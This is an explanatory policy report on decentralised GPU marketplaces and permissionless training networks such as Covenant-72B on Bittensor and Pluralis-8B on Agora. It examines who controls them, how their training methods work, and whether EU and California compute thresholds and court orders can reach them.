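# Can AI regulation reach decentralised compute and data networks?

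## What decentralised compute and data networks are, and why AI rules target computing power

Decentralised compute and data networks are online systems through which many independent owners rent out, pool or sell the data and graphics processor time that AI training uses. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. Software matches the parties, and payment is in crypto tokens. Many of these networks are permissionless, so anyone who meets the technical rules can join without approval from a network owner.

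AI law developed around single companies that train models in data centres they own or rent. Legislators in the EU and California tied special duties to the amount of computing power used to develop a model, partly because governments can find and measure large computing facilities and cut off access to them. It is less clear what such rules can do when hundreds of strangers in dozens of countries own the computing power.

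### The blockchain underneath

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, so no operator can alter it alone. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) likens it to a public bulletin board on which every viewer sees the same messages.

A token is a transferable unit on the blockchain that networks use for payment, reward, voting or access. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that runs automatically when its conditions are met. It can, for instance, release a customer's deposit to a GPU owner once a rental ends. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that makes decisions through token votes and smart contracts instead of a board of directors. Votes are usually weighted by tokens held, so a few large holders can outvote everyone else. A validator checks or scores other participants' work, which affects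 who gets paid and whose work the network uses.

Ordinary GPUs do the AI training, while the blockchain serves as the ledger. Allen and colleagues explain that every computer maintaining a smart-contract blockchain repeats every calculation, which makes the chain too expensive for heavy computing. The ledger is often hard to shut down, as blockchains are reputed to be, but the GPUs are easier to shut down because each one sits in somebody's building and draws power from somebody's grid.

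Promoters also use the word "decentralised" loosely. Allen and colleagues reserve it for systems that no single entity, or small group of entities, meaningfully controls, and they say that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only".

### GPU marketplaces, training networks and data exchanges

On a GPU marketplace such as Akash, many independent owners rent out GPU time to customers who run their own jobs. On Akash, a customer posts a request, owners bid for it, and the two sides agree a lease. The blockchain records the request, the bids, the lease and the payment, according to *Performance Analysis of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Networks and Centralized Clouds* (2024). The customer then sends a container, a package holding a program and everything it needs to run. *Are you a DePIN?* (2025) classes Akash as a "decentralised physical infrastructure network", the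 industry's name for a scheme that uses tokens to attract owners of physical equipment.

Decentralised compute networks attract customers with low prices. Akash reported average savings of 70 to 85% against Amazon's cloud, though Allen and colleagues warn that the price of a GPU-hour can be misleading. Machines in different places exchange data over the public internet, so a job that needs a lot of communication may take long enough to cancel the saving.

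In a compute marketplace, the customer chooses the model, the data and the code, and keeps the result. This matters legally because it means the run has an operator, just as it would on a conventional cloud. That operator may still be hard to name, since cryptocurrency systems let people open accounts and move money without identifying themselves.

A training network is a system in which many independent parties contribute computing power to one shared training run. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) likewise distinguishes training a model across many individual sites from training one party's model on rented decentralised compute. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly feeds the model data, measures its error (the "loss") and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. In the most common method of sharing this work, each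 participant trains a copy of the model for a while on a separate slice of the data, then sends the others a summary of how the parameters changed. The network averages these summaries, everyone loads the updated model, and the next round begins.

Early runs over the open internet relied on vetted contributors. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes a run that dropped the vetting: people trained a language model of 1.2 billion parameters without registering with anyone, and received tokens in proportion to how useful their updates were. An open door of this kind invites cheats and freeloaders, so the network needs a way to tell good work from bad. The mechanism in that run, Gauntlet, later served a much larger model, and *Covenant-72B* (2026) sets out how it works:

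- A validator takes a participant's update and measures the model's loss on a small batch of data before and after applying it. An update that lowers the loss earns a better score.
- Testing everyone would cost too much, so the validator tests some participants each round and keeps a running ranking of them all. It also runs quick checks on every participant, for example that their copy of the model is in step with the main one.
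- Each participant has an assigned portion of the data. If an update helps more on random data than on the assigned portion, the participant probably did not do the assigned work and receives a negative score.
- The validator combines the results, selects the contributors whose updates count in that round and announces the selection to the network.

Anyone may join such a run, but joining does not guarantee any influence on the model. Somebody also had to write the test. Bittensor, the blockchain that hosted the 1.2-billion-parameter run, has "subnets", each a self-contained market for one kind of AI work. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) explains that each subnet's creator defines, off the blockchain, what participants must do and how validators score them.

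A data exchange is a network on which dataset owners use tokens to sell or license access. On Ocean Protocol, one of the exchanges that Allen and colleagues survey, a publisher issues tokens linked to a dataset, and anyone who holds one can use the data. The publisher can also keep the data where it is stored and let the buyer send a program to run on it, so that the buyer receives only the results. Sellers have reason to want this because, unlike a GPU-hour, which can be used only once, a dataset can be copied, mixed with other data and resold by a buyer who receives it.

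### Decentralised training and distributed training

Large AI companies also train models across distant sites, and policy papers often confuse this with what training networks do. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) propose using "distributed" for training across several physically distant pools of compute under one coordinating organisation, and "decentralised" for training on compute that a community provides, with no central coordinating entity. They classify training runs by how many parties contribute compute and how many locations it is in.

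| | Compute in one location | Compute in many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One contributing party** | Centralised training: Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI | Distributed training: GPT-4.5, from OpenAI |
| **Many contributing parties** | No known example | Decentralised training: INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the startup Prime Intellect |

The same technical advance helps projects in both cells on the right. Copies of a model in training used to need constant synchronisation over very fast links inside one building. Newer methods let each copy work alone for longer, often cutting communication by a factor of 500, so ordinary internet connections may be enough. The largest training runs already drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025, and companies spread them over several sites because that much power is hard to obtain at one. Community projects distribute training because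 they want models that the big companies do not own.

The table has a weakness for legal purposes because it counts suppliers and sites, whereas the definition of decentralised training depends on coordination. INTELLECT-1, for example, had many contributors but also a company behind it. Kryś and colleagues note that a network can be centralised in its algorithm, when all copies of the model synchronise through one server, or in its operations, when an organisation assigns the work and monitors the machines. A network of equals would have neither form of centralisation, and in mid-2025 they knew of no training protocol that had achieved this. "Decentralised" is therefore best read as a matter of degree, with full decentralisation still a goal.

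GPU marketplaces are also hard to classify. A customer can rent machines from fifty owners in many places and run one training job on all of them. This is in substance distributed training on rented hardware, because the customer alone directs the work.

### Why regulators chose computing power

AI development depends on data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) calls these the AI triad. Compute governance means overseeing AI through the chips and data centres needed to build and run it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for this approach, arguing that compute matters a great deal to AI and that governments can regulate it.

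On importance, they point out that the compute behind notable AI systems grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Developers paid for the growth because it worked: a model's error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size rise together, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. (Scaling laws are much less reliable on how a model will do at any particular task.)

The argument that governments can regulate compute rests on four properties. One is that large-scale compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs a large building, permits and a grid connection. An authority that finds the building still needs the owner's reports to know what runs inside it.

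Compute is also excludable, because whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip busy with one job can't do another. It is much harder to stop people from using published data and algorithms, which can be copied almost for free. The US government found this in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

Quantifiability is the simplest of the four properties. Officials can count chips and read their speed and memory from a specification sheet, but nobody can measure a research team's talent that way. The last property is a concentrated supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML could make, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. They rated compute "high" on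 all four properties and did not rate data, algorithms or talent "high" on any of them.

They also had a reason to act during training instead of waiting until people used a model to cause harm. Running one copy of a finished model takes fairly little compute, and copies spread by upload or theft, so a regulator who looks only at deployment will miss many of them.

Decentralised training weakens some parts of the case for targeting compute more than others. Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote that compute might become harder to detect if training across many data centres or on lower-quality chips became more viable. The other properties seem less affected, because GPUs in small sites come from the same few factories as GPUs in large ones, and their owners can still unplug them. Kryś and colleagues add that the new methods change how developers can use compute without reducing how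 much they need. Enthusiasts expect decentralised training to have a larger effect. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents it as a direct attack on the bottleneck that compute governance depends on. The paper says networks of small actors can build capable models outside the big data centres if developers can break training into pieces that suit consumer machines, and much depends on whether they can.

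### The thresholds

A compute threshold is the total amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Bernabei and colleagues give the EU figure in operations per second, which is a measure of speed. This is an easy mistake because the two quantities have nearly the same abbreviation. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP for each parameter and each word-fragment of text, so a model of 70 billion parameters that reads 1.2 trillion word-fragments needs about 5×10^23 FLOP.

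Three figures matter most:

- **10^23 FLOP** is the EU's indicative sign of a general-purpose AI model. It comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), and it applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The European Commission's *General FAQ* allows exceptions both ways: a model above the line may be too narrow to qualify, and one below it may be general enough.
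- **10^25 FLOP** is the point at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, with the text of the AI Act as of July 2026, still shows this figure. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below it.
- **10^26 operations** is the line for a "frontier model" in California, under a statute that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same number in 2023, before President Trump revoked it.

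Recital 111 of the AI Act describes training compute, counted in FLOP, as "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do, not as a measure of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats compute as an initial filter and considers other measures, including evaluations of a model's capabilities. One advantage of using compute as a filter is that a developer can calculate it before training starts.

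### An invented network

Real networks differ in their details and change quickly, so an invented one makes a steadier test for the law. It is a training network that also buys from a data exchange, and these are its parts:

- A company writes the training software and publishes it.
- A foundation holds the treasury, which pays for the run in tokens, and the upgrade keys, the cryptographic keys that let their holder replace the code of the network's smart contracts.
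- Some 300 GPU owners in 40 countries supply the machines. None of them needed anyone's permission to join.
- Validators score the owners' work each round and so decide whose updates enter the model.
- Token holders vote, as a DAO, on which runs the treasury will fund.
- One person proposes the run. The proposal fixes the model's design, the data and the budget, and the token holders approve it.
- A data exchange supplies part of the training data.
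- Another company, with no role in the training, hosts the finished weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download.

This network belongs with INTELLECT-1 in the category of many parties in many locations in Kryś and colleagues' table. It is not a pure case, because the foundation could change the rules on its own and the validators stand between the owners and the model.

The run comes in two sizes, which fall on different sides of the EU's systemic-risk line.

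| Threshold | Small run: 5×10^23 FLOP | Large run: 2×10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (EU, general-purpose model) | Above, five times over | Above, 200 times over |
| 10^25 (EU, systemic risk) | Below, at one-twentieth | Above, twice over |
| 10^26 (California, frontier model) | Below, at one two-hundredth | Below, at one-fifth |

The thresholds apply to all the computing that goes into a model, whoever supplies it. If the 300 owners share the large run equally, each contributes about 7×10^22 FLOP, which is below even the lowest figure in the table. Their combined total is about twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

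## Who controls a network that anyone can join

In the invented network, 300 GPU owners joined without needing anyone's permission. The foundation could still rewrite the smart contracts, and the validators could leave any owner's work out of the model. "Permissionless" means only that nobody can turn a newcomer away. Somebody may still be able to expel participants, decide what they earn, change the software or stop the run, and on real networks different people often hold these powers.

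Two training runs from 2026 divide control in very different ways. In March, the startup Covenant AI released Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters, on a system called Agora between 14 May and 23 June. Both teams call their runs permissionless.

### Getting in

*Covenant-72B* describes two of the earlier, vetted runs, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, as "whitelisted". INTELLECT-1 ran on at most 14 nodes with 112 H100 chips between them. A node is a machine, or a group of machines, that takes part in a network as one unit. Consilience is a 40-billion-parameter model from the Psyche project. A whitelist lets the organisers control who takes part, and it gives an authority someone to ask about who trained the model.

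Covenant-72B had no such list. Participants registered on Subnet 3 of the Bittensor blockchain, whose whitepaper, as Lui and Sun quote it, promises that workers "can exist globally and anonymously". The equipment requirement kept most people out. The developers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips, and some brought more.

Popular accounts have blurred this. BlockEden.xyz's blog post *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) refers to training "on residential internet". That is fair as a description of the connection, since the developers timed the run's communication at 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. A good home line can supply those speeds, but few homes have a server with eight B200s.

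At least 70 participants contributed, judging by their identities on the blockchain. The developers treat this as a minimum because an identity can pass from one owner to another. But the count may be too high, since one person can register several identities, which the designers of the scoring system listed among the tactics they had to defend against.

Pluralis asked for much less hardware but guarded the entrance. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that 330 contributor nodes took part over 40 days. A node needed a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a reasonably quick connection. Two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, made up 55% of the nodes. Each one had to get past the Authorizer, a server program that Pluralis operated:

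1. The owner's machine logs in and asks to join.
2. The Authorizer checks that the machine is powerful enough, that other participants can reach it, and that it runs an unmodified copy of Pluralis's software.
3. If there is room, the Authorizer assigns the machine to whichever part of the model is short of computing power. If not, it refuses.
4. It issues a signed credential. Other machines check the signature themselves and reject any machine that lacks one.

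The credentials expire quickly, so Pluralis could expel a participant by not renewing theirs. Its staff could also change the entry requirements during the run.

The run held about 60 contributors at a time. The Authorizer refused 99.98% of the 3.3 million requests to join, nearly always because the run was full. Waiting machines sent the same request thousands of times, so this rate overstates how hard it was to get in. Of the 612 applicants, counted by internet address, 208 got in at least once, typically after waiting about six hours.

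Pluralis-8B roughly fits the definition of a permissionless network, since software approved applicants on technical grounds, regardless of who they were. But Pluralis wrote the rules, could change them at short notice, and kept a record of every account and the machines attached to it, though it did not personally know many of the 176 operators the paper thanks.

### Scoring the work and paying for it

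On a network with no gatekeeper, the validator has most of the control over who matters. In Gauntlet, the system behind Covenant-72B, the before-and-after test of an update is one subtraction:

score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

Here θ is the current model, Δ is the participant's update, β is the step size used to test it, and L is the loss on a sample of data. If the loss is 2.410 without the update and 2.408 with it, the score is 0.002. A harmful update gets a negative score.

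The final ranking determines both whose updates enter the model and who gets paid. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* gives the payment rule for the earlier run, which trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The validator subtracted the lowest score from everyone's, squared the results and divided the tokens in proportion to the squares. If three participants are 0, 1 and 3 points above the lowest score, their squares are 0, 1 and 9, so they receive 0%, 10% and 90% of the tokens.

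The designers squared the scores to encourage an owner with ten GPUs to run one strong participant instead of ten weak ones. In the same run, only the fifteen highest scorers influenced the model, all equally. Whoever sets the exponent and the cut-off therefore decides what sort of participant can make a living on the network.

The Covenant-72B training run accepted work from up to 20 participants per round. On average, 24.4 participants submitted work and 16.9 had it accepted, so about three in ten contributed nothing to the model in a typical round. Some had failed a check, and others had submitted poor-quality updates. Rejecting their work has much the same effect as expelling them, but doesn't require knowing their names.

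Bittensor is meant to spread the validator's power. A subnet can have several validators, each with tokens at risk as a stake, and the blockchain combines their scores to set payments. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, however, a single validator, the one with the largest stake, supplied both the list of accepted participants and the location of the saved model from which newcomers started. The designers called this a simplification that later versions could remove. *Covenant-72B* still describes selection by "the validator", in the singular.

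Each participant uploaded their updates to a storage folder at Cloudflare, a US internet infrastructure company, rather than to the blockchain, and gave the others the credentials to read the folder. The validator fetched and scored the files, and then everyone downloaded the winning ones. Participants therefore did not have to connect to one another directly, and the storage service recorded a reliable time for each upload. The designers concede the drawback that all communication passes through the cloud provider.

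The storage also matters to a regulator because even participants who were anonymous on the blockchain needed a Cloudflare account. Cloudflare could remove one participant by closing their account, or halt the run by closing every account, at least until the participants moved to another company's storage. The earlier version's use of a common storage standard suggests they could make that move.

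Covenant AI also steered the run during training. Participation was lower than planned, so its staff held the learning rate (the size of the adjustments in training) constant for 13,500 steps to extend the schedule. When progress stalled near the end, they reduced the weight of each round's combined update from 1 to 0.65. They chose the data, including a higher-quality mixture for the last phase, and trained the chat version "offline", away from the network. They needed no participant's consent for any of this, which will matter in deciding who counts as the model's developer.

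### The keys to Bittensor

Bittensor's subnets share one blockchain, so whoever can replace that blockchain's program can change the rules for all of them. *Governance*, a page in Bittensor's documentation, calls this power "sudo", after the command that gives someone full control of a computer. It belongs to the "Triumvirate", three cryptographic keys held under the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor. According to Bittensor's developer documentation, any two keys are enough to use this power, and the Foundation appointed the developers who hold the keys.

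Bittensor's token holders do not vote on upgrades. The network once had a "senate" of its largest validators, but the developers have removed that code. The invented network is more democratic than Bittensor in this respect, because its token holders at least choose which runs to fund.

The keyholders have a lot of control over how participants earn money. Bittensor's *Releases* describes an upgrade in July 2026 that changed how the blockchain hands out new tokens. Subnets must now meet a minimum level of market demand, and idle subnets stop earning. Another upgrade, in October, let each subnet's owner divide the subnet's income. The owner may take up to 33% and give validators up to 50%, but the people who do the computing must get at least 33%. Subnet owners therefore also have considerable power, within limits that the keyholders set.

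Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) proposes a replacement. A selected group of up to 20 people could submit proposals, and two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve each one within seven days. A second group of up to 32 voters, drawn from the largest stakers and the owners of the most valuable subnets, would then have one to two days to object. The proposal would take effect unless at least 51% of this group voted against it. Taostats (2026), a Bittensor data service, says the aim is to take decisions away from "a centralized team at the Opentensor Foundation".

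The system was still not running in early August 2026, and none of the upgrades Bittensor has listed since then introduces it. Even if it is introduced as designed, ordinary token holders will have no vote, and two Triumvirate members will still be able to stop any proposal.

The computers that maintain the blockchain raise the same issue. According to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search*, a community news report, the Foundation plans to gradually spread their operation across several organisations to make the chain harder to shut down. The plan implies that a small group was running them at the time.

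### Covenant AI leaves

On 9 April 2026, a month after releasing its model, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, explained the decision by calling the promise that no single entity controls Bittensor "a lie". He said that Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder, had effective control of the Triumvirate and deployed changes whenever he liked. Both men knew the system well, having written the Gauntlet paper with four other people the year before.

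Dare accused Steeves of four hostile acts. Steeves replied the next day, and The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) sets out his answers.

| Dare's allegation | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| He suspended the flow of new tokens to Covenant's subnets | He has no such ability. He sold some of his tokens in those subnets because they were not running, which changed the flow as any sale does |
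| He took away Covenant's power to moderate its own chat channels | He stopped Dare from deleting posts for a time, because Dare was removing honest criticism, and later restored the ability |
| He deprecated Covenant's infrastructure | He was not sure what this meant |
| He timed large, visible token sales to put pressure on Covenant | The sales were not large, and came to under 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams |

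The two accounts of the token flow differ less than they seem to. A Bittensor subnet's income depends on trading in its token, so a big holder can reduce that income by selling, without any special powers. Such a sale could be pressure or ordinary investment, depending on the holder's motive, which neither statement can prove. Steeves concedes in his reply that he had the power to overrule Dare on the chat channels and had used it.

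Steeves did not answer the larger charge about the Triumvirate. Bittensor's own documentation supports half of it, since three keys under one foundation control upgrades and nobody else gets a vote. The documentation does not show that Steeves controls the people who hold the other keys. Dare also had an interest in making the break look as bad as possible for Bittensor, and other users criticised him for leaving without warning his community.

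After Covenant AI left, Bittensor's token fell 15% within two hours, from $338 to $285, but the network kept running. Less than two weeks later, BlockEden.xyz wrote about plans to train a trillion-parameter model on Subnet 3, which Covenant AI had abandoned. A training network can survive the departure of the company that built it, as long as the code is public and enough participants stay.

Steeves, known online as "Const", responded with a reform meant to loosen control over subnets. Ownership would follow "conviction", a measure of how many of a subnet's tokens someone has locked up for the long term, so that a committed challenger could take over from an owner who was pulling out. The change arrived in July, and by August a challenger had to reach a threshold of 18%. Yet TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* notes that takeovers would not begin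 until a further sudo transaction switched them on. That transaction needed the Triumvirate's keys.

### A model in seven pieces

Each participant in Covenant-72B held a complete copy of the model. Agora can use gaming cards because Pluralis cut its model into seven consecutive stages and gave each machine a copy of only one. A coordinating program, the "trainer", sends a piece of text to a machine in the first stage, passes the result to a machine in the second, and so on until a machine in the last stage computes the loss. Corrections then travel back along the same route. The copies of a stage diverge as they learn from different text, so every 20 steps they average 5% of their parameters.

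Contributors could join only the five middle stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages on its own machines, eight in one and sixteen in the other, and kept four machines in each middle stage. Only Pluralis machines did the averaging, because a contributor who dropped out halfway through would have spoiled that part of the average for everyone. Pluralis also saved the model's state to cloud storage every 500 steps, and new contributors loaded their stage from there.

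Avraham and colleagues say that the run "was not decentralized" and that a protocol with no central orchestration remains a goal. Pluralis could have stopped training at any time by switching off its first-stage machines, which contributors had no way to replace.

They also write that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". That is true of the contributors, whose machines each held one stage. It is hard to apply to Pluralis, which had machines in all seven stages and saved the checkpoints, and so had everything it needed to put the model together.

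### Models that nobody can take away

Someone who sees only one stage at a time could still eventually copy the whole model by leaving and rejoining under new names, copying a different stage each time. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), who also work at Pluralis, propose a defence in *Unextractable Protocol Models*. Their motive is commercial. If participants can copy the model, nobody has to pay the network to use it, and the people who supplied the computing power cannot recover their costs. The researchers want model weights to be excludable like GPUs, meaning that people who don't pay can be kept from using them.

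The method keeps changing the stages so that copies fit together only if they were taken at the same moment. Suppose, for example, that one stage multiplies its input by 3 and the next by 4, for a total of 12. The network picks a random number, say 5, then multiplies the first stage by it and divides the second by it. The stages now multiply by 15 and 0.8, which still makes 12. Later the network does the same with 2, giving 30 and 0.4, again 12. A thief who copied the first stage after the first change and the second stage after the second change has 15 and 0.4, which make 6 instead of 12, so the stolen model gives wrong results.

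In a real model, large random matrices replace the 5 and the 2, and the machines discard each matrix after using it. To repair the mismatch, the thief would need the product of all the matrices used in between. Newcomers must also wait for two changes before joining, so nobody can leave one stage and enter another quickly enough to need only a matrix they have already seen.

The gain in security comes from what time does for the thief. Let p be the thief's share of all the nodes, R the number of copies of each stage, S the number of stages and T the number of time steps. While the odds are small, the chance of collecting a full set is:

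- about (pRT)^S without the defence
- about (T − 2)(3pR)^S with it, for the transformer design that language models use

If a model has seven stages, a thief who stays twice as long multiplies their chance of success by 128 in the first case and by roughly two in the second. The estimate assumes that the thief controls a small part of the network and that each stage has few copies. Splitting the model into stages does not protect it from an operator that has machines in every stage at once, as Pluralis did.

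Long and colleagues tested the method on two small models, of about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Ten thousand changes had almost no effect on the models' predictions, and a change every 30 seconds slowed their answers by 3%. A thief could still stitch mismatched stages together and retrain the result, but this took at least 60% of the text needed to train from scratch, a saving of at most 40%. Avraham and colleagues present the technique as an extension of their approach, but do not include it in their description of the Pluralis-8B run.

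If the method works at scale, authorities will have no website to order to take down a model file, and no participant will be able to hand over the model or delete it. But the model could not spread by download either. It would exist only while the network ran, and it would be lost if every copy of one stage went offline and nobody had a backup. Something would also have to assign machines to stages and enforce the waiting period. On Agora, the component that assigns machines belongs to Pluralis.

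### GPU marketplaces

A GPU marketplace has no shared model to protect, so nobody needs to judge the quality of anyone's training. The remaining powers are over listing, payment and access to customers.

Control of Akash is fairly spread out. Machine owners compete for each request, so a customer refused by one can go to another. The customer's deposit is held in escrow on the blockchain, and the owner draws on it as the lease runs. Hardware checks are voluntary. An auditor can sign a statement about an owner's machines, and a customer can insist on a signature from an auditor they trust. Overclock Labs, the company that created Akash, maintains a website for renting machines. It could drop an owner from that site, but customers could still find the owner through the blockchain and rent with other software.

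io.net is more like an ordinary intermediary. The company runs the site where owners register machines and customers order clusters of them. It also tests whether a machine really contains the GPU that its owner claims. An owner whom io.net removes loses access to its customers, whatever the blockchain records.

On either marketplace, the owner of a machine can still end a customer's job by unplugging it.

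### Where a court order could land

A court order works only if it names a person or company that the court can reach and that can comply. That person or company has to be identified separately for each layer of these systems. The invented network has upgrade keys and validators like Bittensor's and, like Covenant-72B, a separate company that hosts the finished model.

| Layer | Covenant-72B on Bittensor | Pluralis-8B on Agora | Could a court order reach it? |
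|---|---|---|---|
| **Chain** | Computers whose operation the Opentensor Foundation planned to spread across several organisations | No blockchain in the training system; Pluralis kept the membership records | Yes for Pluralis. For Bittensor, yes while few organisations run the computers, and less so as they spread across countries |
| **Software** | Covenant AI wrote the training code; two of three Foundation-appointed keyholders can upgrade the chain | Pluralis | Yes for future versions. Copies of published code stay in circulation |
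| **Admission** | Nobody; the chain registers anyone who follows its rules | Pluralis, through the Authorizer | Yes for Pluralis. On Bittensor, only by making the keyholders change the rules |
| **Validation** | The Gauntlet validator | Pluralis, whose machines did all the averaging | Yes for Pluralis. A Bittensor validator must first be identified |
| **Storage** | Cloudflare, with a separate account for each participant | Pluralis, in rented cloud storage | Yes, and the storage company can comply without help from the network |
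| **Payment** | The chain, under a formula that the keyholders can change | Pluralis kept contribution scores | Hard for a single token payment; easier through the keyholders |
| **Website** | Covenant AI | Pluralis | Yes, but training can continue without a website |
| **Hosting of the weights** | Hugging Face, a model-sharing site | Pluralis, which held the saved checkpoints | Yes for the host. Nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded |

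## How large a model these networks can train

Covenant-72B is the largest model that a permissionless network is known to have trained. Training took about 4.8×10^23 FLOP, nearly five times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model but about one-twentieth of its threshold for systemic risk. Until recently, training a model this large over ordinary internet connections was impossible because the copies of the model had to exchange too much data during training.

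### Why slow links ruled it out

In conventional training, each machine holds a copy of the model and works on its own batch of text. After every batch, the machines pool their corrections to the model so that all the copies stay identical. Each correction contains one number for every parameter, so it is about as large as the model.

Links inside a data centre carry hundreds of gigabits per second, while a typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters:

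- One correction is 671 billion numbers of 32 bits each. Sending one and receiving one takes about 8 days.
- Training takes about 235,000 steps.
- The whole run therefore takes about 5,000 years.

If the machines had to finish each exchange within ten minutes, the largest model they could train this way would have about 600 million parameters.

### Fewer and smaller updates

One remedy is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each machine takes up to 500 training steps alone before the machines average their changes, which cuts traffic by up to 500-fold. The machines' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the result differs from ordinary training, but the researchers found only a small loss of quality.

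Another is to shrink each update. SparseLoCo, the method behind *Covenant-72B*, does both. A participant trains alone for 30 steps and then prepares its update:

1. It subtracts its new parameters from the ones it had at the start of the round. The difference is the update.
2. It divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and keeps only the 64 largest in each block.
3. It rounds each of those to 2 bits and adds 12 bits to record the number's position in the block.
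4. It saves whatever it left out, shrinks it by 5% and adds it to the next round's update. A small correction that keeps recurring therefore gets through eventually.

A full block takes 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits and a compressed one takes 64 × 14 = 896, which is 146 times smaller. The participants also exchange updates only every 30 steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of about 4,400.

The developers report that each exchange took 70 seconds after 20 minutes of training, so the GPUs were computing 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, each exchange took 8.3 minutes after 38 minutes of training, so the GPUs were computing 82% of the time.

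The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds that the developers give. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 16 gigabits. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second takes more than two minutes, and downloading everyone else's at 500 megabits per second takes about nine more. Speeds eight times higher would bring the total close to 70 seconds, so the developers may have meant megabytes, or the speeds may apply to each of a participant's eight GPUs. In either case, participants needed a connection of several gigabits per second, which few homes have. At the stated speeds, the method would still work, but the GPUs would be busy less than two-thirds of the time.

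### Splitting the model

Pluralis splits the model into seven stages so that contributors don't have to hold all of it, but their machines have to pass intermediate results to one another for every piece of text.

In Pluralis-8B, a piece of text is up to 4,096 word-fragments long, and each fragment produces 5,120 numbers at every handover. At 16 bits per number, a full-length text produces about 336 megabits, which take 1.7 seconds to send on the slowest connection Pluralis allowed. Avraham and colleagues designed the model so that a hundredth as many numbers can carry the same information, which cuts the handover to about 17 milliseconds plus the delay on the line. In practice, a contributor's machine typically spent 276 milliseconds computing and 139 milliseconds waiting for data.

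Larger models suit this approach better. Doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between stages but roughly quadruples the arithmetic within each stage, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

### What it costs to add participants

Averaging many separately trained copies wastes some of the work. According to Epoch AI, eight copies under DiLoCo need about 1.5 times as much compute as one copy to reach the same quality. If the cost rises by the same factor whenever the number of copies grows eightfold, then n copies need 1.5^(log₈ n) times as much:

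| Copies in training | Compute needed for the same quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.5 times |
| 64 | 2.3 times |
| 300 | 3 times |
| 10,000 | 6 times |

Epoch AI gives the figure for 10,000 copies but calls the reasoning naive, because it extrapolates from measurements on only one to eight copies. The figure is also specific to DiLoCo, and newer methods may do better or worse. The number of copies matters here, rather than the number of machines. Pluralis had 330 contributor nodes over the whole run, but only about 15 copies of each middle stage at a time.

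Compute thresholds count the FLOP a training run uses, regardless of how efficiently it uses them. If each of the invented network's 300 owners trained a copy of the model, the network's large run of 2×10^25 FLOP would produce a model that a data centre could match with about 7×10^24. Only the network's model would exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold, although the two models would be equally good.

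### The runs in FLOP

As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter for each word fragment the model reads. About two are used to process the fragment (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out the corrections to the parameters. AI researchers call these fragments "tokens", but they are unrelated to crypto tokens. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and read about 1.1 trillion fragments, so its training took about 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or 4.8×10^23, FLOP.

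| Model | Parameters | Word-fragments | FLOP | Compared with 10^23 | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | 0.6 times | 1/170 |
| Consilience (first-run checkpoint) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | 2.9 times | 1/35 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | 4.8 times | 1/21 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6×10^22 | 0.26 times | 1/390 |

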